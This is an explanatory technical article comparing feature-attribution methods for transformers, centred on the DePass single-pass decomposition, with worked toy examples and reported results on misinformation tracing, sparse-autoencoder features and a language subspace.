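# Single-pass feature attribution in transformers, compared with gradients and ablation

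## What it means to attribute a transformer's output

Feature attribution divides the credit for a model's output among the things that produced it. Given the prompt "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", a language model will normally continue with "Alice". An attribution method gives each word of the prompt, or each internal part of the network, a number called an attribution score for how much it contributed to that prediction. Researchers use these scores to check which evidence an answer depends on and, in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks), to find the parts of the network that carry out a task.

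There are three broad ways to compute attribution scores for transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. The first is to split the model's internal vectors into additive parts and carry those parts through the network in a single forward pass, as *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does. The second is to differentiate the output. The third is to remove a part and run the model again. These methods often give different scores on the same prompt, usually because they measure different quantities.

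### The parts of the model

A decoder-only transformer, such as GPT or Llama, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. It first looks up an embedding, a vector of d numbers, for each token. Each position i then carries a running vector xᵢ, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back.

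A layer has two stages. Attention moves information between positions, and then a feedforward network, the MLP, works on each position separately. Before each stage the model rescales the vector. Llama and many other models use RMSNorm for this:

x̂ᵢ = γ ⊙ xᵢ / r(xᵢ)

Here r(xᵢ) is the root mean square of the entries of xᵢ, γ is a learned vector, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. A hat always marks a normalised vector.

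The attention stage consists of several heads working in parallel. At position i, head h gives a weight to each position j up to and including i:

aʰᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( x̂ᵢ W_QKʰ x̂ⱼᵀ / √dₕ )

Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to one; dₕ is the width of the head. These weights are the attention pattern, and the matrix W_QKʰ is the query-key path, which determines where the head reads. A second matrix, W_OVʰ, is the value path and determines what the head moves. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the result as a plain sum over heads and source positions:

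uᵢ = xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aʰᵢⱼ x̂ⱼ W_OVʰ

The MLP then adds its own output. Each of its neurons, numbered k, has a key vector fₖ and a value vector vₖ, both fixed after training. The key works as a pattern detector. The closer the match between the normalised state and the key, the more of the value the neuron adds:

mᵢₖ = σ(ûᵢ · fₖ)

xᵢ′ = uᵢ + Σₖ mᵢₖ vₖ

The function σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and mᵢₖ is the neuron's activation. The vector xᵢ′ enters the next layer as its xᵢ. After the last layer the model normalises the state at the final position n and compares it with a vector wₜ for every token t in the vocabulary:

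zₜ = x̂ₙ · wₜ

The number zₜ is the logit of token t. A last softmax, over the whole vocabulary, turns logits into probabilities.

Most of this is addition and matrix multiplication. Only three things stand in the way of writing the logit as a sum of contributions from the input: the scale r, the softmax in the attention pattern and the function σ. The first is easy to deal with. Ferrando and colleagues note that normalisation becomes a fixed linear step (plus a constant, in LayerNorm) once one treats its scale as a constant. With r at its actual value, the logit splits exactly:

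zₜ = Σ c · (γ ⊙ wₜ) / r(xₙ)

where c runs over everything that any part of the model added at position n: the embedding, each head's output, each MLP's output. This is direct logit attribution, the simplest decomposition there is. Its limit is that it credits only the last part to handle the information. If a late head copies "Alice" to the final position, that head gets the score, and the token "Alice" and the earlier layers get none of it.

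Tracing credit further back also requires dealing with the attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment of running the model twice, recording every attention pattern on the first run and using the recorded patterns in place of fresh ones on the second. In the simplified models they study, which have attention layers but no MLPs or normalisation, fixing the patterns makes the logits a linear function of the tokens, so there is an obvious way to divide credit among the tokens.

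### Choosing the output and the components

Attribution methods usually explain the logit of the predicted token, because it is a sum of contributions from the model's components. But softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. A component that adds 2 to every logit in the vocabulary receives a score of 2, even though it changes no probabilities. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) therefore subtract the vocabulary's average unembedding vector from wₜ, the predicted token's unembedding vector, before scoring.

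The logit difference is a more specific target than a single logit. For the prompt above, it is the logit of "Alice" minus the logit of "Bob", computed by replacing wₜ with the difference of the two token vectors. If a head raises the logit of "Alice" by 1 and that of "Bob" by 3, it scores +1 on the plain logit of "Alice" and −2 on the difference. Both scores are correct, but the difference isolates the choice between the two names and leaves out whatever led the model to expect a name at all. Whether that helps depends on what the researcher wants to know. Using the difference also requires the researcher to choose the alternative token.

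Users of a model encounter its probabilities, but a probability does not split into parts the way a logit does, and it responds less to changes in the logit as it approaches 1. At a probability of 0.5, a small increase in the token's own logit raises the probability by a quarter of that increase, compared with about a hundredth at 0.99. A component can therefore look unimportant only because the token's probability was already close to 1.

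The other decision is what to score. Input tokens are the natural choice for someone who wants to know which words mattered. For internal parts, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives attention heads and MLP blocks as the common units, with single neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that represents a hidden state using a few active directions out of many) as alternatives. Finer units show more detail, since an MLP block can score 0 while two of its neurons score +5 and −5. There are also many more of them. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still favour, has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons.

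Single coordinates of the residual stream make poor components for attribution. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no coordinate is special. Researchers instead score subspaces of the stream, such as a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Inside the MLP, the nonlinearity σ acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons in the same way would change the model's behavior. Individual neurons are therefore more likely to be meaningful.

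Token scores and head scores are two ways of dividing the same logit, so adding the two sets together would count it twice.

### Share, sensitivity and removal

How much a component mattered to a transformer's output can mean at least three things: what share of the output it supplied, how the output would respond to a small change in it, and what would happen without it.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an investment example to distinguish the output's sensitivity to an input from that input's contribution to the output. A model predicts capital in ten years as C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, with 100,000 dollars in x₁ and 1,000 dollars in x₂, for a total of 115,000 dollars. An extra dollar adds 10 dollars if invested in x₂ but only 1.05 dollars in x₁, so x₂ ranks higher by sensitivity. x₁ ranks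 higher by contribution because it supplies 105,000 dollars of the total, compared with 10,000 from x₂. Neither ranking is wrong. Removing either input would lower the total by exactly its contribution, because the model is linear.

Decomposition splits the output into shares by writing it as an exact sum of labelled parts. This usually requires holding fixed, at its value from the original run, anything that would otherwise prevent such a sum. Gradients measure how the output responds to a small change in a component, and one backward pass gives the derivative with respect to every component. Multiplying each derivative by the component's value, a method called input×gradient, converts this rate of change into an amount. Ablation measures the effect of removing a component by overwriting it with zero, an average or its value on another prompt, then rerunning the model from there and recording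 the change in output.

In a linear model with zero as the reference point, a feature's input×gradient score, its share of the output and the effect of removing it are equal. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for the four gradient-based methods and one removal method they examine, the scores match the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly. One number per feature cannot record how features interact.

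### A gate and its content

The simplest interaction is a product. For example, if y = g·v, token A might set the gate g = 1 and token B the content v = 3, so that y = 3. Every attention head computes such products when it multiplies the weight aʰᵢⱼ by the content x̂ⱼ W_OVʰ, and different tokens can determine the weight and the content.

Decomposition with the gate frozen treats g as the constant 1, so y = 1·v and the whole output of 3 comes from v. Token B scores 3 and token A scores 0.

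Input×gradient gives A and B a score of 3 each. The derivative of y with respect to g is v = 3, which is multiplied by g = 1 to get A's score. The derivative with respect to v is g = 1, which is multiplied by v = 3 to get B's score.

Removal gives each token a score of 3, because setting either g or v to zero lowers y from 3 to 0.

*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one, then multiplies each input's average by the change in that input. With a baseline of zero, the path is g = α, v = 3α, with α going from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to g is 3α, which averages 1.5, and g changes by 1, so A scores 1.5. The derivative with respect to v is α, which averages 0.5, and v changes by 3, so B also scores 1.5.

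| Method | Token A (gate) | Token B (content) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition, gate frozen | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Input×gradient | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Removal, one token at a time | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Input×gradient overshoots because it counts the product once through each factor. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) derives the same doubling in general form for the gates of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Removal overshoots because each token is necessary for the whole output, so removing either one lowers y by 3, and removing both also lowers it by only 3. The two methods agree here because y is linear in each factor with the other held fixed, and they would give different results if the function were curved.

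### Completeness and faithfulness

An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the output it explains. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines this relative to a baseline, so the scores must sum to the output on the real input minus the output on the baseline. In relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass a score backward through the layers, this property is called conservation and must hold from each layer to the next. In the gate example, the output is 3 on the real input and 0 on the baseline, so the scores must sum to 3. The frozen decomposition and integrated gradients are complete, but input×gradient and single removals are not.

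Completeness fixes the total credit but not how to divide it between two factors that are multiplied together. This problem also arises in recurrent networks, an older architecture that uses gates throughout. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) gives all the credit to the content and none to the gate, on the ground that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass by setting how much content gets through. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) compares this rule with others that divide the credit equally or in proportion to the two values. In the gate example, A and B get 0 and 3 under the first rule, 0.75 and 2.25 under the proportional rule, and 1.5 each under the equal split, so the total is always 3. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose the equal split for Mamba and report that it did better in their tests than freezing one factor,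 though that result is for Mamba models.

The scores depend on the baseline as much as on the rule. If the path of integrated gradients starts at g = 1 and v = 0, with the gate already open, A scores 0 and B scores 3, the same as when the gate is frozen. Freezing a gate means taking its setting as given and attributing only what passed through it.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed, regardless of how sensible it looks to a reader. We can judge it only against a specific question. A score of 0 for token A is faithful as a claim about content, since none of the 3 came from A, but it is badly wrong as a claim about dependence, since there is no output without A.

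Something similar happens in real models. Chen and colleagues traced credit through GPT-2 small, with its attention weights and neuron activations frozen, on prompts like the one about Alice and Bob. Earlier researchers had identified the heads responsible for this task by intervening on the model. First-layer components received high credit, even on control prompts in which no name repeats and the task is absent. The previously identified heads in layers 2 to 6, however, appeared among the traced sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first-layer components act like a bias term, contributing a constant amount on any prompt, and they acknowledge that a component can contribute a lot without being causally necessary.

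In DePass, the frozen parts sum exactly to the original hidden state, and Hong and colleagues claim both faithfulness and completeness on that basis. The exact sum establishes completeness but not faithfulness, since scores of −97 for A and 100 for B would also sum to 3.

An attribution map also needs to do more than look convincing. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour explanations close to their own expectations. In their example, integrated gradients highlighted the empty middle of a handwritten zero, which looks like a good reason to see a zero, while removing one pixel at a time produced a more scattered map. They then blanked out pixels in the order each map ranked them. Following the scattered map's ranking changed the output faster at first, and the integrated gradients ranking had a larger effect only after about 20 pixels. They interpret this to mean that single removals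 better describe the effect of each pixel alone, while integrated gradients better describe the effect of many pixels together.

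## The decomposed forward pass, step by step

Early explanations of transformers used only the attention weights and ignored most of the model's arithmetic. If position 2 gave token 1 a weight of 0.75, for example, researchers credited token 1 with three quarters of what ended up at position 2. They arrived at the decomposed forward pass by adding the missing arithmetic.

### From attention weights to token vectors

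A toy model makes it easier to see what each correction changed. Suppose every hidden state is a single number and normalisation leaves it alone. Token 1 has the state 2 and token 2 has the state 1. At position 2, the model's only attention head gives a weight of 0.75 to token 1 and 0.25 to token 2, and its value path multiplies by 2. After attention, position 2 holds

1 + 0.75·2·2 + 0.25·1·2 = 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5

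Token 1 supplied 3 of this. Token 2 supplied 1.5, made up of the 1 already at its position and 0.5 through the head.

In a real model, attention weights become harder to interpret with depth. By the upper layers, every position holds a mixture of many tokens, so a weight on position 5 is no longer a weight on token 5. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, showed this with a six-layer model they trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Ranking the words by this change and by the final layer's attention weights gave a rank correlation of only 0.29 (1 would mean the same ranking, 0 no relation).

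Their remedy, attention rollout, follows the weights back to the input. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix W and mixes in the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual stream carrying each position's own state forward:

A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

Multiplying these matrices across layers adds up every path from an input token to the final position, each weighted by the product of the weights along it. This raised the rank correlation to 0.71. The gain was much smaller on DistilBERT, a pretrained model tested on sentiment analysis, where the correlation with a gradient-based ranking rose from 0.09 to 0.13.

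Rollout accounts for depth but still uses only attention weights. In the toy model it scores token 1 at 0.375 and token 2 at 0.625, which ranks them in the wrong order. It assumes that the head and the residual stream matter equally, and it ignores the size of what the head moves. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because of their simplifying assumptions. Rollout remains in use, but *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of movement through attention, not of how the hidden states evolve.

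*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) scores token j by the length of the whole vector that a head adds from it to position i, aʰᵢⱼ x̂ⱼ W_OVʰ. BERT, an encoder (a transformer in which each position can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones), puts large attention weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, yet changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. The paper helps explain this by showing that the transformed vectors these weights multiply are short. For the separator token, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so a head that attends to it strongly still adds very little.

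*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) added the residual stream and normalisation to the decomposition. The method subtracts each part's own mean from it and divides the result by the standard deviation of the whole state, so the parts add up exactly to the normalised state, apart from a constant. Later decomposition methods rely on the same step. Using this method, Kobayashi and colleagues estimated that other positions account for 18.8% of a position's state after attention in BERT-base, averaged over layers and measured by vector length, compared with the 48.6% implied by rollout's equal mixing.

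This accounting gives the correct 3 and 1.5 for the toy model. In a real model, though, length has no sign and isn't tied to any one output token, so a vector of length 3 may push the prediction towards "Alice" or away from it. Direct logit attribution avoids this problem by comparing each part with the vector of a particular output token, but it credits only the last component to handle the information. Researchers lacked a way to trace credit back to the input and still express it in logits.

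*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) supplied a decomposed forward pass for encoders that classify text. Two earlier methods, GlobEnc and ALTI, had split the states into vectors within each layer, but they then lost the vectors' directions by reducing each one to a single number and combining the numbers across layers by rollout. Suppose a state is the sum of (10, 0) from token A and (0, 1) from token B, and a head in the next layer reads only the second coordinate. Everything the head moves comes from B, but assigning credit by vector length would give A ten elevenths of it.

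DecompX keeps a separate vector for every input token at every position and carries each one through attention, normalisation, the MLP and the final classifier. At each nonlinearity, it multiplies each token's share of a neuron's input by the ratio of the neuron's output to its total input. The final scores show how much each token counts for or against each label. To test whether keeping the vectors separate matters, Modarressi and colleagues removed the MLP and bias terms from DecompX, so that it differed from GlobEnc mainly in how it connects the layers. Masking the tokens this reduced version picked still lowered the predicted label's probability more than masking the tokens GlobEnc picked.

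*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023), from the same conference, presented an exact split for decoder-only models. The method carries one vector for each input token and one for the biases, which are constants the model adds whatever the input. Subtracting a token's part from the final logits gives a next-token distribution without that token's contribution, and this doesn't require a second run. Using this measure, Oh and Schuler found that the context words with the largest effect on a prediction were mainly those that tend to occur together with the predicted word, followed by those grammatically related to it.

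*Beyond Word Importance* (2018) presents an earlier, similar method for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. The method, contextual decomposition, splits the LSTM's state into a part due to a chosen word or phrase and a part due to everything else. According to *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), this split is only approximate because the contributions of different words interact nonlinearly.

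### The DePass algorithm

DePass (Hong et al., NeurIPS 2025) extends this approach to generative models and to parts other than input tokens. A researcher can split the hidden states at any layer into any parts of interest and follow them to the output. The attention patterns, neuron activations and normalisation scales keep their values from the ordinary forward pass.

Start with M parts at every position i:

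xᵢ = Σₚ xᵢₚ

The label p means the same thing everywhere. If part 3 stands for the third token of the prompt, then xᵢ₃ is what the third token has contributed to position i, for every i.

Before attention, DePass normalises every part by the scale of the whole state:

x̂ᵢₚ = γ ⊙ xᵢₚ / r(xᵢ)

Dividing each part by its own scale would inflate the small parts and shrink the large ones, and the results would no longer add up to x̂ᵢ.

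Attention then moves the parts between positions. Part p at position i collects part p from every position j that the head reads:

uᵢₚ = xᵢₚ + Σₕ Σⱼ aʰᵢⱼ x̂ⱼₚ W_OVʰ

Hong and colleagues' equation omits the sum over j and uses the states before normalisation. Reproducing the model's attention output requires summing over j and using the normalised states.

The MLP is harder, because each neuron responds to the sum of the parts and has only one activation, mᵢₖ. DePass holds that activation fixed and divides the neuron's output among the parts. It first measures how well each part matches the neuron's key fₖ, then turns the matches into shares with a softmax:

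sᵢₚₖ = exp(fₖ · uᵢₚ) / Σₗ exp(fₖ · uᵢₗ)

xᵢₚ′ = uᵢₚ + Σₖ sᵢₚₖ mᵢₖ vₖ

Here l runs over all M parts. Softmax is only one possible rule for the shares, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they chose it heuristically.

These steps repeat in each remaining layer. At the end, DePass normalises the parts at the final position n once more and compares each with the vector of the output token t:

zₜₚ = x̂ₙₚ · wₜ

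The number zₜₚ is part p's attribution score for that token.

To see why the scores add up to the logit, sum each step over p. In the normalisation step every part has the same divisor, so the normalised parts add up to x̂ᵢ. The attention step only multiplies by fixed weights and matrices and adds, so the order of summation does not matter:

Σₚ uᵢₚ = xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aʰᵢⱼ x̂ⱼ W_OVʰ = uᵢ

In the MLP, each neuron's shares sum to one, so the parts together receive exactly mᵢₖ vₖ from neuron k. Therefore, if the parts sum to the original state before a layer, they also sum to the original state after it, and the final scores sum to zₜ.

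The argument works for any set of shares that sum to one, including random ones, so it lends no support to softmax in particular.

The equations also omit biases. If a model has biases, the decomposition must include them, or its parts will not add up to the full hidden state. Oh and Schuler put them in a separate vector. Modarressi and colleagues divide each bias among the tokens, giving more to those whose parts have a larger absolute dot product with it.

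We can now run the whole procedure on the toy model, with one part per token. After attention, the parts at position 2 are 3 and 1.5, as calculated above.

Suppose the MLP has a single ReLU neuron with an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 0.4. The neuron receives 4.5, which is positive and so passes through unchanged, and adds 0.4·4.5 = 1.8 to the state. The shares are

part 1: e³ / (e³ + e¹·⁵) = 20.09 / 24.57 = 0.818

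part 2: e¹·⁵ / (e³ + e¹·⁵) = 4.48 / 24.57 = 0.182

so part 1 gets 1.47 of the neuron's output and part 2 gets 0.33.

| Position 2 | Part 1 | Part 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before attention | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After attention | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Added by the neuron | 1.47 | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| Final state | 4.47 | 1.83 | 6.3 |

If the output token's vector is also 1, its logit is 6.3, with 4.47 from token 1 and 1.83 from token 2. Token 1 supplied two thirds of the neuron's input but gets over four fifths of the credit for its output, because exponentials exaggerate differences. A proportional split would have given final contributions of 4.2 and 2.1. Neither method assigns any credit for the frozen attention weight of 0.75.

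### Choosing the parts

The steps above are the same whatever the parts represent. Only the starting split changes.

| Parts | Where the split starts | Parts at position i | Number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | Embedding layer | The embedding in part i, zero in all others | One per token |
| Attention heads | After the attention stage of one layer | The output of each head, and the state before attention | Heads + 1 |
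| MLP neurons | After the MLP of one layer | mᵢₖ vₖ for each neuron k, and the state before the MLP | Neurons + 1 |
| Subspace | Any layer | P xᵢ and (I − P) xᵢ | 2 |

In the last row, P is the matrix that projects a state onto the subspace, and (I − P) xᵢ is whatever remains.

Splitting by heads lets DePass trace information to an earlier head than direct logit attribution does. Suppose a head in layer 5 writes "Alice" at one position and a head in layer 20 copies it to the final position. Direct logit attribution would credit the layer 20 head. If DePass starts from the heads of layer 5, the copied vector keeps the layer 5 head's label, so DePass credits that head instead.

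If the split starts at layer 20, the head there gets credit for the same vector, so a researcher should not add scores from different starting layers together.

For tokens, Hong and colleagues score the example "The capital of France is" against two possible continuations, "Paris" and "known". The last column below subtracts one set of scores from the other. Because the parts do not depend on the output token, this difference is the DePass attribution of the logit difference between "Paris" and "known".

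| Token | "Paris" | "known" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.39 |
| The | 1.20 | 1.91 | −0.71 |
| capital | 8.94 | 6.00 | 2.94 |
| of | 1.02 | 1.41 | −0.39 |
| France | 5.06 | 1.80 | 3.26 |
| is | 1.20 | 1.41 | −0.21 |

"Capital" contributes much more than "France" to the logit of "Paris". But "capital" also contributes a lot to the logit of "known", so "France" contributes slightly more to the difference between the two logits. Another capital city would be a more natural alternative to "Paris" than "known" and might favour "France" more clearly, but the example does not include one.

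To score a word that consists of several tokens, a researcher can group its tokens into a single part at the start. The resulting score differs from the sum of the separate token scores. In the prompt "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the tokens "Catal" and "onia" score 6.16 and 1.27, a total of 7.43. As a single part, "Catalonia" scores 6.38, and the combined score of the other words is higher by almost exactly the difference.

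The softmax shares cause this, since every other step is linear. In the toy model, splitting token 1's part of 3 into two parts of 1.5 leaves three equal parts, each with a third of the neuron's output. Token 1's two parts then get 1.2 together, instead of 1.47. Splitting a part can also raise its total, because even a part that hardly matches a neuron gets some of that neuron's output. A DePass score therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides everything, including the rest of the prompt.

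### Tracing misinformation to its source

DePass can stop before the output and explain an intermediate quantity. If v is a direction in the residual stream, the amount of v in the state at position i splits over the parts in the same way as a logit:

v · xᵢ = Σₚ v · xᵢₚ

Hong and colleagues use this to find the words that mislead a model. Their prompts contain a false statement followed by a question. For CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts with false alternatives, the statement might be that the mother tongue of the actress Go Hyeon-jeong is French, and the question would be what her mother tongue is. The correct answer is Korean. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model chooses between one correct and one incorrect answer after the false statement.

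They first trained a linear probe at each layer to separate truthful prompts from untruthful ones, using the hidden state of the prompt's final token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a single direction in the hidden state. Accuracy often exceeded 90% in the middle and later layers. They then applied the probes from layer 10 upward to every token in the prompt and averaged each token's results. A token counted as suspect if its average probability of being untruthful was above 0.5.

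The existing method TACS (truth-aware context selection) deletes the suspect tokens and runs the model again. But attention moves information between tokens, so a token late in the prompt can look untruthful because its state contains something copied from an earlier token. Deleting the late token leaves the earlier one in place. Hong and colleagues instead used DePass to split the states of the suspect tokens by input token, averaged the contributions to the untruthful direction, and deleted the input tokens that contributed most, removing as many as TACS would have.

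Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Model | Test | No statement | False statement | After TACS | After DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | CounterFact | 57.52 | 10.16 | 25.68 | 43.13 |
| | TruthfulQA | 66.10 | 33.05 | 43.57 | 46.51 |
| Llama-2-13B | CounterFact | 60.68 | 4.88 | 13.06 | 34.90 |
| | TruthfulQA | 73.56 | 38.92 | 49.33 | 53.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CounterFact | 60.63 | 3.30 | 16.03 | 59.16 |
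| | TruthfulQA | 83.60 | 70.26 | 71.48 | 76.62 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | CounterFact | 72.20 | 9.51 | 33.29 | 55.62 |
| | TruthfulQA | 89.96 | 65.61 | 74.54 | 76.87 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | CounterFact | 44.04 | 3.51 | 17.75 | 43.32 |
| | TruthfulQA | 71.24 | 46.14 | 60.10 | 51.90 |
| Qwen2-7B | CounterFact | 39.43 | 6.54 | 23.91 | 29.68 |
| | TruthfulQA | 77.23 | 47.25 | 68.42 | 64.87 |

On CounterFact, DePass did better with all six models. The most striking case was Llama-3.1-8B, where the false statement cut accuracy from 60.63% to 3.30%. TACS raised it to 16.03% and DePass to 59.16%.

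The results on TruthfulQA are weaker. DePass scored higher than TACS with the four Llama models, usually by a few points, but TACS scored higher with both Qwen2 models. Guessing would score 50% on this test, and Llama-2-7B remained below that with either method.

CounterFact may suit DePass because its false statements are short and usually depend on one or two words. Deleting "French" from the example above leaves nothing to mislead the model. A misconception in TruthfulQA can take up a whole sentence, so it may not be traceable to a small set of tokens. Hong and colleagues do not explain the difference.

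Both methods deleted the same number of tokens, so DePass did not win on CounterFact simply by deleting more. The experiment supports the idea that it is better to trace an untruthful signal to its source than to delete the tokens where it appears. It is weaker evidence for DePass in particular, because Hong and colleagues did not trace the same signal with another attribution method, such as the gradient of the probe's output. They also did not delete random tokens from the false statement, which would have shown how much of the recovery comes merely from garbling it.

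### Features and a language subspace

A sparse autoencoder feature also corresponds to a direction in the hidden state, so DePass can split its activation by input token. Researchers usually label such features by the words on which they are active, but those words may not be what activates them. Hong and colleagues examined three features of Llama-3.1-8B, using an existing autoencoder and labels.

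One feature in layer 31 is labeled "climate change and its associated impacts". In a prompt about climate change and urban planning, it is active on "climate", on the next word, "change", and on "environmental" some twenty tokens later. Its activation on "change" is 15.69, to which "climate" contributes 16.50 and "change" itself only 0.56, while some other tokens contribute negative amounts. Its activation on "environmental" is 7.47, to which "climate" contributes 9.44 and "environmental" itself −0.66. The activation on "environmental" therefore comes from the earlier mention of the climate.

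The other two cases are similar, but the contributions are less concentrated. A feature for economic topics has an activation of 7.34 on the word "and", of which 4.75 comes from "economics" at the start of the prompt and 1.98 from a nearby "economic". A feature for simplicity is active on "yet" in the phrase "a simple yet trendy breakfast option", mostly because of "simple".

Hong and colleagues present these three hand-picked examples as case studies. They did not remove "climate" and check whether the feature still responds to "environmental". It might, if the model draws on the word "environmental" itself when "climate" is absent.

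In their last experiment, Hong and colleagues tried to separate the language of a prompt from its meaning. They translated CounterFact prompts into several languages and trained classifiers on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B to identify a prompt's language. The classifiers' weight vectors define a language subspace. At layer 15 they split each state into its projection onto this subspace and the remainder, which they call the semantic subspace. They carried both parts through the remaining layers, compared each with the vocabulary as if it were a complete final state, and listed the five highest-scoring tokens.

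For the question "What is Thomas Joannes Stieltjes's native language? It is", the semantic part gave "Dutch" as its top token for the English, French and German prompts. The language part gave common words or fragments from the language of the prompt, such as "the" and "an" in English or "nicht" and "eine" in German. When Qwen2-7B was asked about the city where Charles Alfred Pillsbury died, the semantic part gave "Minneapolis" as its top token in French, German and Spanish. In English, "Minneapolis" was not among the top five, which included "order", "which" and "Charles".

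The success of the semantic part is less surprising than it looks, because that part contains nearly the whole state. A classifier for a few languages has only a few weight vectors, so the language subspace covers only a few directions out of thousands. The language part's result is more informative, because even this small part still produces words in the right language after being carried forward separately through half of the network.

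Hong and colleagues also plotted the language parts of many prompts in two dimensions and found that they clustered by language. This is weak evidence about DePass, because they had chosen the subspace because it separates languages. A stronger test would be to remove the language subspace at layer 15, run the rest of the model normally, and check whether the model still gives the right answer but no longer reliably in the right language.

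## Dividing the output of a nonlinear layer

An MLP takes no information from other positions, but it can change how much each word already mixed into its input contributes to the state. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in BERT and GPT-2. For example, in the prompt "She loves math rather than engaging in", the MLP in GPT-2's third layer strengthens the contribution of "rather" to the state at "than".

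Measuring such an effect requires dividing each neuron's output among the words that contributed to its input. No division is uniquely correct, because the neuron applies a nonlinear function σ to the sum of its inputs, and σ(3 − 2) is not σ(3) + σ(−2). Completeness requires the shares to add up to the output, but many divisions do that.

### Rules for a single neuron

A ReLU neuron that receives 3 from part 1 and −2 from part 2 has a total input of 1, so its output is 1. Below, qₚ is the input from part p, q is the total input and m = σ(q) is the output.

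DePass divides the output by a softmax over the inputs:

m · exp(qₚ) / Σₗ exp(qₗ)

This gives part 1 a score of 0.993 and part 2 a score of 0.007. Softmax shares are always positive, so part 2 gets a little credit even though it reduced the output.

DecompX uses a proportional share:

(m / q) · qₚ

Modarressi and colleagues arrive at this by replacing the activation function with a straight line through zero and the neuron's actual operating point. Every part is then multiplied by the same slope, m/q. Here the slope is 1, so the scores are 3 and −2. The method requires σ(0) = 0, since otherwise there would be some output even with no input to credit. Modarressi and colleagues also assume that σ never decreases. GELU, the smooth variant of ReLU used in BERT and GPT-2, does decrease for some negative inputs, but they ignore this because the values there are small.

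Kobayashi and colleagues instead apply *integrated gradients* to the activation function alone. They raise all the inputs together from zero to their actual values and average the slope along the way. Since the neuron only responds to the total, the slope is the same for every part, and the integral has a simple solution:

qₚ ∫₀¹ σ′(αq) dα = qₚ · (σ(q) − σ(0)) / q = (m / q) · qₚ

This is again the proportional share. Kobayashi and colleagues call DecompX's rule a coarse linear approximation and their own exact, but the two rules produce the same scores when given the same inputs. The proportional formula also makes their numerical integration unnecessary.

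Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, give a different answer. They average the effect of adding a part over every order in which the parts could be added. Adding part 1 first raises the output from 0 to 3, and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 1, so it scores the average, 2. Adding part 2 first changes nothing, and adding it second lowers the output by 2, so it scores −1.

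| Rule | Part 1 (input 3) | Part 2 (input −2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1 |
| Proportional, integrated gradients | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Fall in output when removed | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The last row shows the effect of removing each part on its own. Without part 1, the neuron turns off and the output falls from 1 to 0. Without part 2, the output rises from 1 to 3. The softmax share is close to the removal effect for part 1, and the proportional share matches it for part 2. No complete rule could match both effects, because they sum to −1 and a complete rule's shares must sum to the output, which is 1.

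Exact Shapley values require evaluating the neuron on every combination of parts, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional part. Kobayashi and colleagues tried the exact calculation and two sampling methods on BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT. All three took more than 15 minutes on a 15-token input, while integrated gradients took less than a second. On ten short inputs, Shapley values and integrated gradients gave similar estimates of how much the MLP changes the mixture of words. This comparison used averages over whole layers, so the two methods could still differ greatly at individual neurons.

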